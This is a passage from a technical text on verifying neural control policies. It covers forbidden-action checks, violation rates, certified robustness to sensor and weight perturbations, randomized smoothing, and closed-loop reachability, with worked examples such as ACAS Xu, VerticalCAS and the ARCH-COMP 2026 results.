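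If the limit is a linear formula in the inputs, a small addition to the network makes it constant. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network controls an aircraft on a taxiway and its output must stay within a band around a linear formula in the inputs. The older VNN-LIB format could not express this comparison between inputs and outputs, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the inputs to the end of the network, and a final layer that does the linear arithmetic.

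The engineer also needs to know what the deployed code does with the network's output. If the code clips the output to the limit, the property holds whatever the network computes. If the policy adds normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, the action can exceed any limit unless the code clips the result.

In some tasks, hardly any action is wrong in itself. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) studied one such task in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. Their centimetre-scale drones resemble the gliding seeds of the plant *Alsomitra macrocarpa* and are carried by the wind. They might one day monitor weather or pollution. A neural controller has to keep the drone close to a target path, so the right output depends on where the drone is relative to that path.

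The study tested a new method for training robust networks with continuous outputs, and formalised the task in the specification language Vehicle and the verifier CORA. The training improved performance and robustness, but Kessler and colleagues describe the improvement as limited in scope and usefulness. They attribute this to systematic limitations of both tools and to the complexity of the drone's motion. CORA's near-perfect result on ACAS Xu is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a task like this.

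### How much of a region fails, and where

A policy with one known counterexample may fail only at that point or across half the region. The preimage of a forbidden action is the set of all inputs in the region that lead to that action. The violation rate is the preimage's share of the region's volume.

The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to work this out by hand. With its constant changed to −0.25, the margin of braking over accelerating is

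m = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.25

where x₁ is the closing speed and x₂ the nearness of the obstacle. A violation is again a state with m ≤ 0.

- **If x₁ ≥ x₂**, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.25, so the violations are the states with x₂ ≤ 0.125.
- **If x₁ ≤ x₂**, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, so the violations are the states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.25.

The two pieces have a combined area of 0.133, which gives a violation rate of 13.3%. In both pieces, the nearness x₂ is at most 0.25, so the obstacle is far away and accelerating may be harmless. The engineer could narrow the claim to x₂ > 0.25, where the property holds.

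Branch and bound can give limits on the violation rate without finding the exact shape of the violating region. Every state with x₂ up to 0.125 is a violation, no state with x₂ above 0.25 is, and the strip in between is mixed, so the rate lies between 12.5% and 25%. Cutting the mixed strip at x₁ = 0.125 shows that its right-hand part has no violations except on its edge, which has zero area. This narrows the rate to between 12.5% and 14.1%.

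In larger networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Exact counting is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues compare several methods that avoid the full cost, on policies for four tasks:

- VCAS, which gives vertical collision-avoidance advice (a later section covers its closed loop)
- balancing a pole on a cart
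- landing a spacecraft
- steering an aircraft back into formation

Each entry in the table gives the share of the unsafe preimage that a method found and the time it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
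| Rejoining formation | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

An exact method found the whole preimage for VCAS, but it took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP had 0% error on every task, while the two probabilistic methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, had errors between 0.02% and 0.5%.

The methods support different claims:

- **Exact enumeration** finds every violation and nothing else, so the policy is safe everywhere outside the listed regions.
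- **An outer approximation** contains every violation and possibly some harmless states. Everything outside it is also proved safe.
- **An inner approximation** contains only violations but may miss some, so it proves nothing about the states outside it.
- **Probabilistic enumeration** gives regions that are correct with a stated confidence, up to a small error.

Finding 90% of the violations helps when deciding where to collect more training data, but it isn't enough for a safety claim because the other 10% could be anywhere.

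Random sampling estimates the violation rate with the least computation. If n states drawn uniformly at random from the region contain no violation, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a million samples, that limit is about three in a million, so violations may still exist. The violation rate differs from the probability of a violation in use, because a policy doesn't visit all states equally often.

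### Dangers that the list leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that no list of prohibitions covers every danger. The head-on property of ACAS Xu covers only about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are harmless, but some are dangerous. For example, the property applies only to relative headings from 3.10 to π, on a scale from −π to π. It does not cover an intruder that points slightly to the other side of head-on, because that intruder's heading is just above −π.

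The ten properties can miss many disagreements between the networks and the full table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with five tables of nearly 90 million states each. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. The tables are also larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe, so part of the disagreement may come from a different version of the table.

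Boniol and colleagues propose deploying the ACAS Xu table itself, compressed without loss into decision diagrams, one of which has 483,638 nodes. To check that an advisory is never given in a forbidden region, a program intersects that region with the set of states that receive the advisory and tests whether the result is empty. This check is exact, but the diagrams keep only the best-scoring advisory for each state, and ACAS Xu also needs the scores to combine its advice when there are several intruders.

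Even a complete list would not prevent permitted actions from leading to harm. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet (7 metres) in that time. The networks provably never advise "clear of conflict" there, but none of the turns they can advise would make much difference. Bak and Tran's closed-loop collisions also show that acceptable advice does not guarantee a safe outcome.

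People usually defend checks of single decisions on the grounds that they need no environment model, so a wrong assumption about brakes, wind or the intruder's behaviour cannot make the proof false. Marzari and colleagues call these checks the most mature kind of policy verification, and existing network verifiers can carry them out directly.

The choice of regions, unlike the proof, depends on assumptions about how the car behaves. The rule d ≤ 2.6v assumes that the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road the car would still brake everywhere in the region, as proved, but it would have to start braking further away, so the engineer would need a larger region and a new query. Prohibitions are therefore most convincing for actions that are wrong under any plausible model, such as accelerating towards an obstacle a few metres ahead.

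## Checking robustness to perturbations

The proofs about forbidden actions assume that the policy receives the true state and that the car carries out the policy's actions exactly. In practice, a distance sensor may be off by half a metre, worn brakes may deliver less braking than the policy selects, and a wet road may give less grip than the environment model predicts. Deviations like these are called perturbations. A policy is robust if every perturbation up to a stated size leaves something important unchanged, such as its choice of action.

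### What changes and what must survive

Perturbations can affect four things:

- **The observation.** The environment is in state s, but the policy receives ŝ, which can be any state in a set B(s) of possible readings.
- **The executed action.** The policy picks an action a, but the machine carries out a + δ.
- **The environment model.** The real transition probabilities P differ from the assumed ones but stay within a set 𝒫.
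- **The stored weights.** The network runs with weights θ + Δ instead of θ, for example after rounding to fit a small chip.

The engineer may want the policy to keep the same action, choose any acceptable action, or earn at least a minimum return. The table gives formulas for the main combinations. Ok(s) is the set of acceptable actions in state s, J is the expected return, and J_min is the lowest return the engineer will accept.

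| Perturbation | What must survive | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | same action | for all ŝ in B(s): π(ŝ) = π(s) |
| Observation | acceptable action | for all ŝ in B(s): π(ŝ) is in Ok(s) |
| Observation | minimum return | for every choice of readings ŝₜ from B(sₜ): J ≥ J_min |
| Executed action | acceptable action | for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: π(s) + δ is in Ok(s) |
| Environment model | minimum return | for all P in 𝒫: J(π, P) ≥ J_min |
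| Stored weights | same action | for all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε: π(s; θ + Δ) = π(s; θ) |

The policy acts on the reading ŝ, but its action must be acceptable in the true state s. If the executed action can also differ from the one the policy requests, the verifier has to prove a stricter limit. For example, if a car must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more, and its brakes may deliver up to 0.3 less than the policy requests, the network has to request at least 2.3. For finitely many states, the interval Markov chains described earlier cover errors in the environment model.

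### Observation errors in a table

An observation error makes a tabular policy act on the wrong entry. If the distance sensor can be off by one metre, a car at 21 metres may act on the entry for 20 metres. A program checks that no such error changes the action by comparing the entries for every pair of neighbouring distances at the same speed. The braking table has 101 distances and 31 speeds, so there are 31 × 100 = 3,100 pairs to compare.

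A table that brakes up to 20 metres and coasts beyond fails this check for 31 pairs, one at each speed. Any table whose action depends on distance must fail somewhere, because if neighbouring states always had the same action, the car would do the same thing at every distance. The engineer therefore has to limit the claim to states away from the distance where the action changes, or require only that the action be acceptable, not identical. For example, both braking and coasting are harmless at 21 metres and low speed.

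Comparing entries does not show how the errors affect a whole run. The delivery robot from the section on finite chains drives on when it is on its path (s0) and steers back when it has drifted off (s1). With correct readings, it fails with probability 1.06%. If its sensor can confuse the two states, the robot may take the wrong action in either one. Steering back while on the path makes the robot leave the path half the time and otherwise changes nothing. Driving on after drifting off delivers the parcel with probability 0.8 and tips the robot over with probability 0.2.

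To find the worst case, imagine an adversary that picks the reading in each state to make failure as likely as possible. It has four strategies:

| Reading in s0 | Reading in s1 | Probability of failure from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1.06% |
| correct | wrong | 2% |
| wrong | wrong | 20% |
| wrong | correct | 25% |

The worst strategy leaves the reading in s1 correct, although a wrong reading there would double the immediate risk of tipping over from 0.1 to 0.2. With the correct reading, the robot steers back and often returns to s0, where a wrong reading sends it off its path again, so it faces the smaller risk many times. An analysis that considered only the immediate risk of each reading would miss this strategy.

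Larger tables have too many strategies to list, but the adversary's problem is itself a Markov decision process. The adversary's "actions" in state s are the readings in B(s), and reading ŝ leads to s′ with probability P(s, π(ŝ), s′). Value iteration then finds the highest probability of failure x(s) by choosing the worst reading in every round:

x(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ P(s, π(ŝ), s′) · x(s′)

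The starting values are the same as before. For the robot, x rises to 0.25 in both s0 and s1.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The general version of this construction comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds the sets B(s) to an ordinary decision process, together with an adversary that replaces each state s with a reading from B(s). The policy acts on the reading, while the environment continues from the true state. If the adversary tries to minimise the return, the worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

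V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to this value. They considered only adversaries whose choice depends on the current state alone. For a fixed policy without memory and finitely many states, a standard result on decision processes shows that remembering the past would not help the adversary.

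Verification evaluates a fixed policy, so it avoids the harder problem of finding the best one. An ordinary finite decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. With an adversary, a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state because raising the value of one state lowers that of another.

The calculation needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. For other cases, Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss of return is at most α · D. Here D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at one of its possible readings. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. The factor is

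α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but the return can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if D is below about 0.5%. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if even one action changes. The formula has been more useful in robust training, as a reason to penalise large values of D.

Reinforcement learning can also train the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training a policy and training an adversary. If a trained adversary lowers the return to 40, the worst-case return is at most 40. A stronger adversary might lower it further, so this method tests robustness but doesn't prove it.

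### The certified radius of a decision

For a neural policy, the usual question is how large an observation error can get before the action changes. Take the two-unit network from the section on verifiers, with closing speed x₁, nearness x₂ and a new constant:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- m = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The car brakes if the action margin m is positive. At the point (0.8, 0.7), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.1 and m is 0.4. Suppose each measurement can be off by up to ε in either direction.

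With interval bounds, h₁ is at least 1.5 − 2ε and h₂ is at most 0.1 + 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 4ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 0.1. This 0.1 is a certified radius. Other methods give larger ones:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.4 − 4ε | 0.1 |
| Linear bounds (for ε above 0.05) | 0.45 − 3ε | 0.15 |
| Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 2ε | 0.2 |

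The last figure is exact. The margin is 0 at (0.8, 0.5), which differs from the original point by 0.2 in one input, and any lower value of nearness makes the margin negative.

A certified radius is a lower limit on the exact radius, because bounds can err only on the pessimistic side. A larger certified radius may therefore reflect a better verifier instead of a more robust policy. An attack, which searches for a nearby input that changes the action, can give an upper limit. If interval bounds certify 0.1 and an attack finds the counterexample (0.8, 0.48), the exact radius is between 0.1 and 0.22.

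Some tools return the smallest harmful perturbation directly, which Landers and Doryab call an adversarial result. If a tool only reports "holds" or "violated" for a given ε, the engineer can approximate the smallest harmful perturbation by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten checks narrow the interval's width from 0.12 to about 0.0001. This precision depends on strict rules for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition allows no numerical tolerance on the input, because a tolerance would enlarge the region and could make a true property false.

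The size of a perturbation also depends on the norm used to measure it. The example limits the change to each input separately, so it uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 28,224 numbers in an image by 1/255 is a perturbation of size 0.004 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.66 in the ℓ2 norm, so radii in different norms are not comparable.

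The same network shows how to check errors in the weights. It has four input weights, two output weights and a constant, all of size 1. If each can be off by a fraction ε, the worst case is h₁ = 1.5(1 − ε) and h₂ = 0.1 + 1.5ε, and the margin becomes

1.5(1 − ε)² − (1 + ε)(0.1 + 1.5ε) − (1 + ε) = 0.4 − 5.6ε

The car still brakes at this point if every weight is within 7% of its intended value. Larger networks are harder to check because uncertain weights multiply uncertain values from the previous layer.

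### Certificates along a run

A policy makes many decisions, and each has its own certified radius. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of decisions that provably stayed the same when every pixel of an Atari game could change by up to 1/255. For policies trained for robustness using linear bounds, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For ordinary policies it was 0%, and an attack reduced the ordinary Pong policy's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21.

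A third Pong policy, trained for robustness in a different way, kept its full score of 21 under the attack, although none of its decisions had a certificate. The policy may well be robust, but its score under one kind of attack does not prove that.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

When a robustness check fails, the car still has to do something. CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) computes bounds while the policy is running and uses them to choose the action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes this method for policies that estimate the value of each action.

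Suppose the network gives accelerating a value of 9 and braking a value of 6 at the observed state. An ordinary policy accelerates. CARRL considers every state that could have produced this observation and bounds both values:

| Action | Value at the observed state | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Brake | 6 | 5 | 7 |

CARRL brakes because braking has the higher lower bound on its value. It also certifies that another action could have been better by at most 5, since no action is worth more than 10 in the true state and braking is worth at least 5.

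This certificate covers the network's value estimates and extends to real returns only if those estimates are correct, which Everett and colleagues assume. In a task where a pole must stay balanced on a cart for 200 steps, an attack cut the average from 200 steps to 105, and their method, CARRL, restored it to 200. An earlier version, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), raised the score from 141 to 180 under random noise. The method also needs a realistic limit on the observation error. When the assumed error was too large, performance fell steeply. In a simulation with a moving obstacle, the agent ran away from it and never reached its goal.

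The extra computation was small for these networks. A decision about the pole took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24. Tighter bounds from a linear-programming solver led to the same action more than 99% of the time for small errors, so the looser bounds were good enough.

### Smoothing a policy with noise

Bounds on a large network are often too loose to certify anything. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs, without analysing the network's layers. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the average output changes slowly whatever the network looks like inside.

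Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to action values. The smoothed value Q̃(s, a) is the average of the network's value for action a when the input has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed policy takes the action a₁ with the highest average. If a₂ is the runner-up, the choice cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where qᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, let σ be 0.1 and let values range from 0 to 10. If braking averages 8 and coasting averages 5, then q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.5 and r = 0.05 × (0.84 − 0) = 0.042.

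The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, which may choose different actions from the original. The engineer therefore has to deploy the smoothed policy, which means running the network many times per decision. The averages are also estimates. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence for each, they could be off by up to 0.19, and allowing for that error reduces the radius to 0.037.

Nobody knows the exact range of a value network, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a set of states and clip any value outside it. Clipping keeps the formula valid, but in the example, an estimated range of 0 to 20 would halve the radius. Raising the noise level makes the averages smoother but brings the values of the two best actions closer together.

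### From single decisions to whole episodes

If no permitted perturbation changes any action on a run, the whole run stays the same, because the first action leads to the same next state, the second action is then also the same, and so on. The 100% rate in Pong therefore guarantees the score on the runs that Zhang and colleagues checked.

This argument fails if even one decision is uncertified. The action may change at that decision, and the run can then enter unchecked states that the original run never visited. In BankHeist, the action could change at about 1.6 of every 100 decisions. But many changed actions do no harm, and a certificate that requires every action to stay the same doesn't take this into account. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Pong player's moves matter much more when the ball is approaching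 the paddle than when it is far away.

For continuous actions, robustness at each step usually means that the action changes only slightly, and slight changes can add up. Suppose a car's sideways offset y from the middle of its lane grows by 10% per step unless it steers, and the policy corrects by 0.1 times the measured offset. If the measurement has an error e, the next offset is

1.1y − 0.1(y + e) = y − 0.1e

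With perfect measurements, the offset stays constant. A measurement error of at most 0.1 metres changes each correction by at most 0.01 metres. These changes can add up, even though the policy looks very robust at each step. A constant error of −0.1 metres pushes the car 0.01 metres further sideways at every step, or one metre after 100 steps.

### Certificates for the return

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most tasks because environments and rewards are too complex to analyse. A year later, two groups obtained such certificates with randomised smoothing, which treats the environment as a black box.

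Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing method adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation the policy receives. The engineer runs many episodes without an attack and estimates p, the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold. The adversary has a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode. It can make larger perturbations at crucial moments and base each one on everything that has happened so far.

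The standard proof for image classifiers doesn't cover such an adversary. An attack on one image shifts the cloud of noisy inputs by a fixed amount, but in an episode, later perturbations can depend on earlier noise, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not help the adversary in the worst case. The lower limit on the probability is the same as for an adversary that spends its entire budget on one number in the first observation. That is a fixed shift, which leads to the formula

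P(return reaches the threshold under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

If σ = 0.2 and the policy reaches the threshold in 95% of episodes without an attack, it reaches it in at least 74% of episodes under an attack with budget B = 0.2, and in at least 36% with B = 0.4. For Pong and cart-pole, the guaranteed average return against any adversary within the budget was higher than the return undefended policies achieved under an actual attack.

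A guarantee against a perturbation budget for the whole episode is much weaker than one against the same limit at every step. Spread evenly over 200 steps, a budget of 0.2 allows only 0.014 per step. Allowing 0.2 at every step would require a budget of 2.83, and the guaranteed probability would then be practically zero.

CROP limits the perturbation at every step instead. Its simplest bound says that over H steps with perturbations of up to ε, the average return of the smoothed policy falls by at most

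ε√H · (J_max − J_min)/σ · √(2/π)

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. With 200 steps and σ = 0.2, perturbations of 0.001 cost at most 5.6% of the range, but for perturbations of 0.02 the limit exceeds the whole range and is useless. Wu and colleagues therefore added a tighter bound on percentiles of the return, and a search for an absolute lower limit. They tested nine kinds of robust training in four environments and report that the guaranteed returns were often close to those under real attacks.

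Both certificates hold only for the environment in which the engineer runs the episodes.

### Robustness checks in 2025 and 2026

Most current tools still check one decision at a time. In the table of methods in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, only three methods cover many steps, and none of them is marked as handling robustness. The survey also notes that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes progress hard to measure.

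Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on single decisions by policies with sensor noise, including policies for balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but bound propagation was faster than exact solvers on the other tasks as the number of checks grew. A 2025 method called PT-LiRPA combines linear bounds with sampling to limit the probability of an unsafe action, without assuming a particular kind of noise.

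Policies with memory remain difficult to verify, because an error in one observation can affect decisions long afterwards. Existing methods usually check a fixed number of steps. Covering longer runs would require determining which memory contents can occur, and verifiers' approximations tend to include many that cannot.

### Whether norm balls describe real disturbances

Most of these certificates cover a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a reference input. Real disturbances rarely have this shape. If the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, a few pixels change completely, far more than a limit of 1/255 per pixel allows. A certified policy can therefore still fail under real disturbances such as fog. A norm ball also contains noise patterns that no camera would produce, so a policy can fail the check because of an image that will never occur.

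The set B(s) can also be something other than a norm ball. Everett and colleagues allow a separate limit for each sensor, including zero for quantities known exactly. In their collision-avoidance task, only the other agent's position is uncertain. For Pong, they let the adversary move the ball down by up to a fixed number of pixels. CARRL then runs the network once for each possible ball position and picks the action with the best worst case. This covers a realistic disturbance exactly, even though the input is an image.

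For the limits on sensor error, Everett and colleagues suggest twice the standard deviation from the sensor's data sheet, which covers about 95% of errors if they are normally distributed. But over 200 independent readings, the chance that every error stays within that limit is less than one in 10,000. A claim about a whole episode therefore needs wider limits or a certificate that allows for occasional large errors, and even then it doesn't cover disturbances that nobody anticipated.

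### Robustly wrong policies

A same-action certificate compares the policy only with itself. A car that accelerates in every state has an unlimited certified radius.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the best policy gets a return of 100. An adversary that can make any state look like any other reduces this to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and picks an action at random gets 50 with or without the adversary, so it is perfectly robust, but its return is half the best policy's when observations are correct.

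The other properties in the table at the start of this section address this problem. The car that always accelerates fails any property that requires an acceptable action for the true state. The random policy meets a minimum return of 50 but not 90. Whether the random policy is the better choice depends on how likely such an adversary is.

A forbidden-action check can also account for sensor errors if the engineer enlarges the region it covers. Suppose a car must brake whenever it is within 20 metres of an obstacle, and its distance sensor can be off by up to half a metre. The engineer uses the verifier to prove that the network brakes for every reading up to 20.5 metres. Any car within 20 metres of an obstacle gets such a reading, so it brakes despite the error.

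## Checking safety over many steps

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still cause a crash several steps later, as happened with the fast car that braked exactly when its rule required. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyze the policy and the environment model together as a closed loop. It can compute all the states the closed loop can reach within a fixed time, or find a region of safe states that the closed loop never leaves, which proves safety for all time.

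### Reachable sets

Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the policy picks the action. The reachable set R₀ is the set of starting states, and each step replaces every state with the one that follows it:

Rₜ₊₁ = {g(x) : x is in Rₜ}

The closed loop is safe for T steps if none of the sets from R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state. It also reaches a goal by step T if at least one of these sets lies wholly inside the goal region.

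Computing these sets exactly is usually too hard for a neural policy, so tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. As with bounds on a single decision, finding no unsafe states in the larger set proves safety, but finding one is inconclusive.

Most physical systems keep moving between the controller's decisions. A typical controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading, so the verification tool must also enclose all the states the system can reach between readings.

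### How the error grows

A system with a single state variable is enough to show the problem. Its next state is

x′ = 1.5x + u

Without control, x grows by half at every step. The policy pushes it back towards zero with u = −clip(x, −1, 1), where clip leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything beyond. This policy is a small ReLU network, because

clip(x, −1, 1) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

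Between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active and the result is x. Above 1, the second unit cancels the growth of the first, so the result stays at 1. Below −1, both units are 0 and the result is −1.

Suppose x starts between 0.4 and 0.6, and every state with |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. In this range u = −x, so x′ = 0.5x and the true next set is [0.2, 0.3]. A verifier that bounds the environment model and the policy separately gets a much larger set:

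- 1.5x lies between 0.6 and 0.9.
- u lies between −0.6 and −0.4.
- The sum lies between 0 and 0.5.

The next steps start from this larger set, so the error grows:

| Step | True set | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| 1 | [0.2, 0.3] | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | [0.1, 0.15] | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| 3 | [0.05, 0.075] | [−1.5, 1.625] |
| 4 | [0.025, 0.0375] | [−3.25, 3.44] |

The verifier can prove safety for three steps but not for four, although the true state is almost at zero by then. The bound of 0.5 after the first step combines x = 0.6 in the environment model with x = 0.4 in the policy. No state has both values, so the policy's correction widens the estimate instead of shrinking it. The true set halves in width at each step, while the estimate widens by a factor of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 until the clipping takes effect.

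### Four ways to limit the growth

**Linear bounds** avoid this error by keeping x in the formula. The verifier can determine which units are active on [0.4, 0.6], so it has u = −x exactly. It substitutes this into the environment model before inserting any numbers and gets x′ = 0.5x, which gives the true set [0.2, 0.3].

This also works when a unit is undecided. Suppose the state starts in [0.5, 1.5] and the policy is u = −x + max(0, x − 1). The ReLU lies between 0 and the line 0.5x − 0.25, so the next state lies between 0.5x and x − 0.25. This gives [0.25, 1.25], which is again the true set, whereas bounding the state and the action separately gives [−0.25, 1.75].

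Li and colleagues apply α,β-CROWN to reachability in this way. They treat the policy and the environment model as one function, bound its outputs over a box of states, and repeat the calculation from the resulting box. But a box does not capture how the state variables depend on each other, so it can be much larger than the set it encloses. Suppose a system with two state variables only rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square set becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, because the box grows at every step while rotation leaves the set's size unchanged.

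**Zonotopes** are sets with flat sides that can tilt, so they follow such a turn exactly. They represent each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. In the one-variable example, the start set is x = 0.5 + 0.1e. Then 1.5x = 0.75 + 0.15e and u = −0.5 − 0.1e, so 1.5x + u = 0.25 + 0.05e. The two terms partly cancel because they contain the same symbol e. An undecided ReLU adds a new symbol for its approximation error, and these errors accumulate over a long run. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the symbols, so they can represent curved sets.

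**Taylor models** describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by less than 0.0003 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Taylor models suit environments modeled by smooth differential equations. A higher-degree polynomial usually leaves a smaller error but takes longer to compute.

**Splitting the start set** works with any of these methods. With separate bounds, if [0.4, 0.6] is split into ten equal pieces, each starts 0.02 wide and is 0.31 wide after three steps, compared with 3.1 for the unsplit set. But each piece grows by a factor of 2.5 per step, so using ten times as many pieces allows only two or three more steps before the bounds are as wide again. The number of pieces also multiplies with each added variable, as it does when splitting inputs for a single decision.

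### ARCH-COMP 2026

An annual event called ARCH-COMP compares tools for closed loops with neural controllers. It runs all of them on the same hardware but does not rank them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks:

- **CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes.
- **CROWN-Reach** combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the environment, and splits the start set into pieces that it processes in parallel.
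- **JuliaReach** uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the environment. In a benchmark where a car reaches its target only at the last moment, it evaluates the polynomial at exactly ten seconds, because the set for the whole last time interval is less precise.
- **immrax** combines linear bounds with boxes or other flat-sided sets, and assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

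The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The benchmarks also cover short periods, from a second for a pendulum to about half a minute for the slowest system.

From 2025 to 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. The benchmarks were the same, and the four tools solved essentially the same problems as the year before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also listed a fifth tool, NNV. JuliaReach improved the most, cutting its time on one pendulum problem from 40 to 14 minutes.

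A violation found in simulation also has to be confirmed, because a simulated run of a differential equation contains numerical errors. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the property, encloses that run in a reachable set to confirm the violation. JuliaReach does something similar from a chosen starting state. For a simple airplane model, it confirmed a violation within the first 0.7 seconds.

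### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. One second of the benchmark runs as follows:

1. The network for the previous advisory receives the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's aircraft, the aircraft's climb rate, and the time τ until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation.
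2. The highest of nine scores determines the new advisory. The options range from "clear of conflict" to strengthened climbs and descents.
3. Unless the pilot is already complying with a repeated advisory, the pilot picks an acceleration from a short list. For "do not descend", the list is g/4, 7g/24 and g/3 upwards, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a strengthened climb, it is only g/3.
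4. The altitude and climb rate change accordingly, and τ falls by one second.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and τ is 25 seconds. The property requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet for ten steps.

The benchmark asks for a proof that covers every choice of acceleration by the pilot. Because some tools cannot handle this efficiently, it also allows two simpler assumptions. The pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The results depend on the starting descent rate:

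| Descent rate at the start, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. JuliaReach checked only the middle acceleration and got the same four results. Each case took less than half a second. For its proofs, CROWN-Reach also checked at every step that the network gives the same advisory across the whole reachable set. If two advisories were possible, a tool would have to follow both.

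A short calculation reproduces the pattern, assuming the network immediately tells the pilot to stop descending. An aircraft descending at speed v with upward acceleration a loses v²/(2a) feet before it levels off. From 129 feet, it can safely lose at most 29 feet.

- At the slowest permitted acceleration, g/4, it loses 24 feet if it starts at 19.5 feet per second, and 31 feet if it starts at 22.5.
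- At the middle acceleration, 7g/24, it loses 27 feet from 22.5 feet per second and 35 feet from 25.5.

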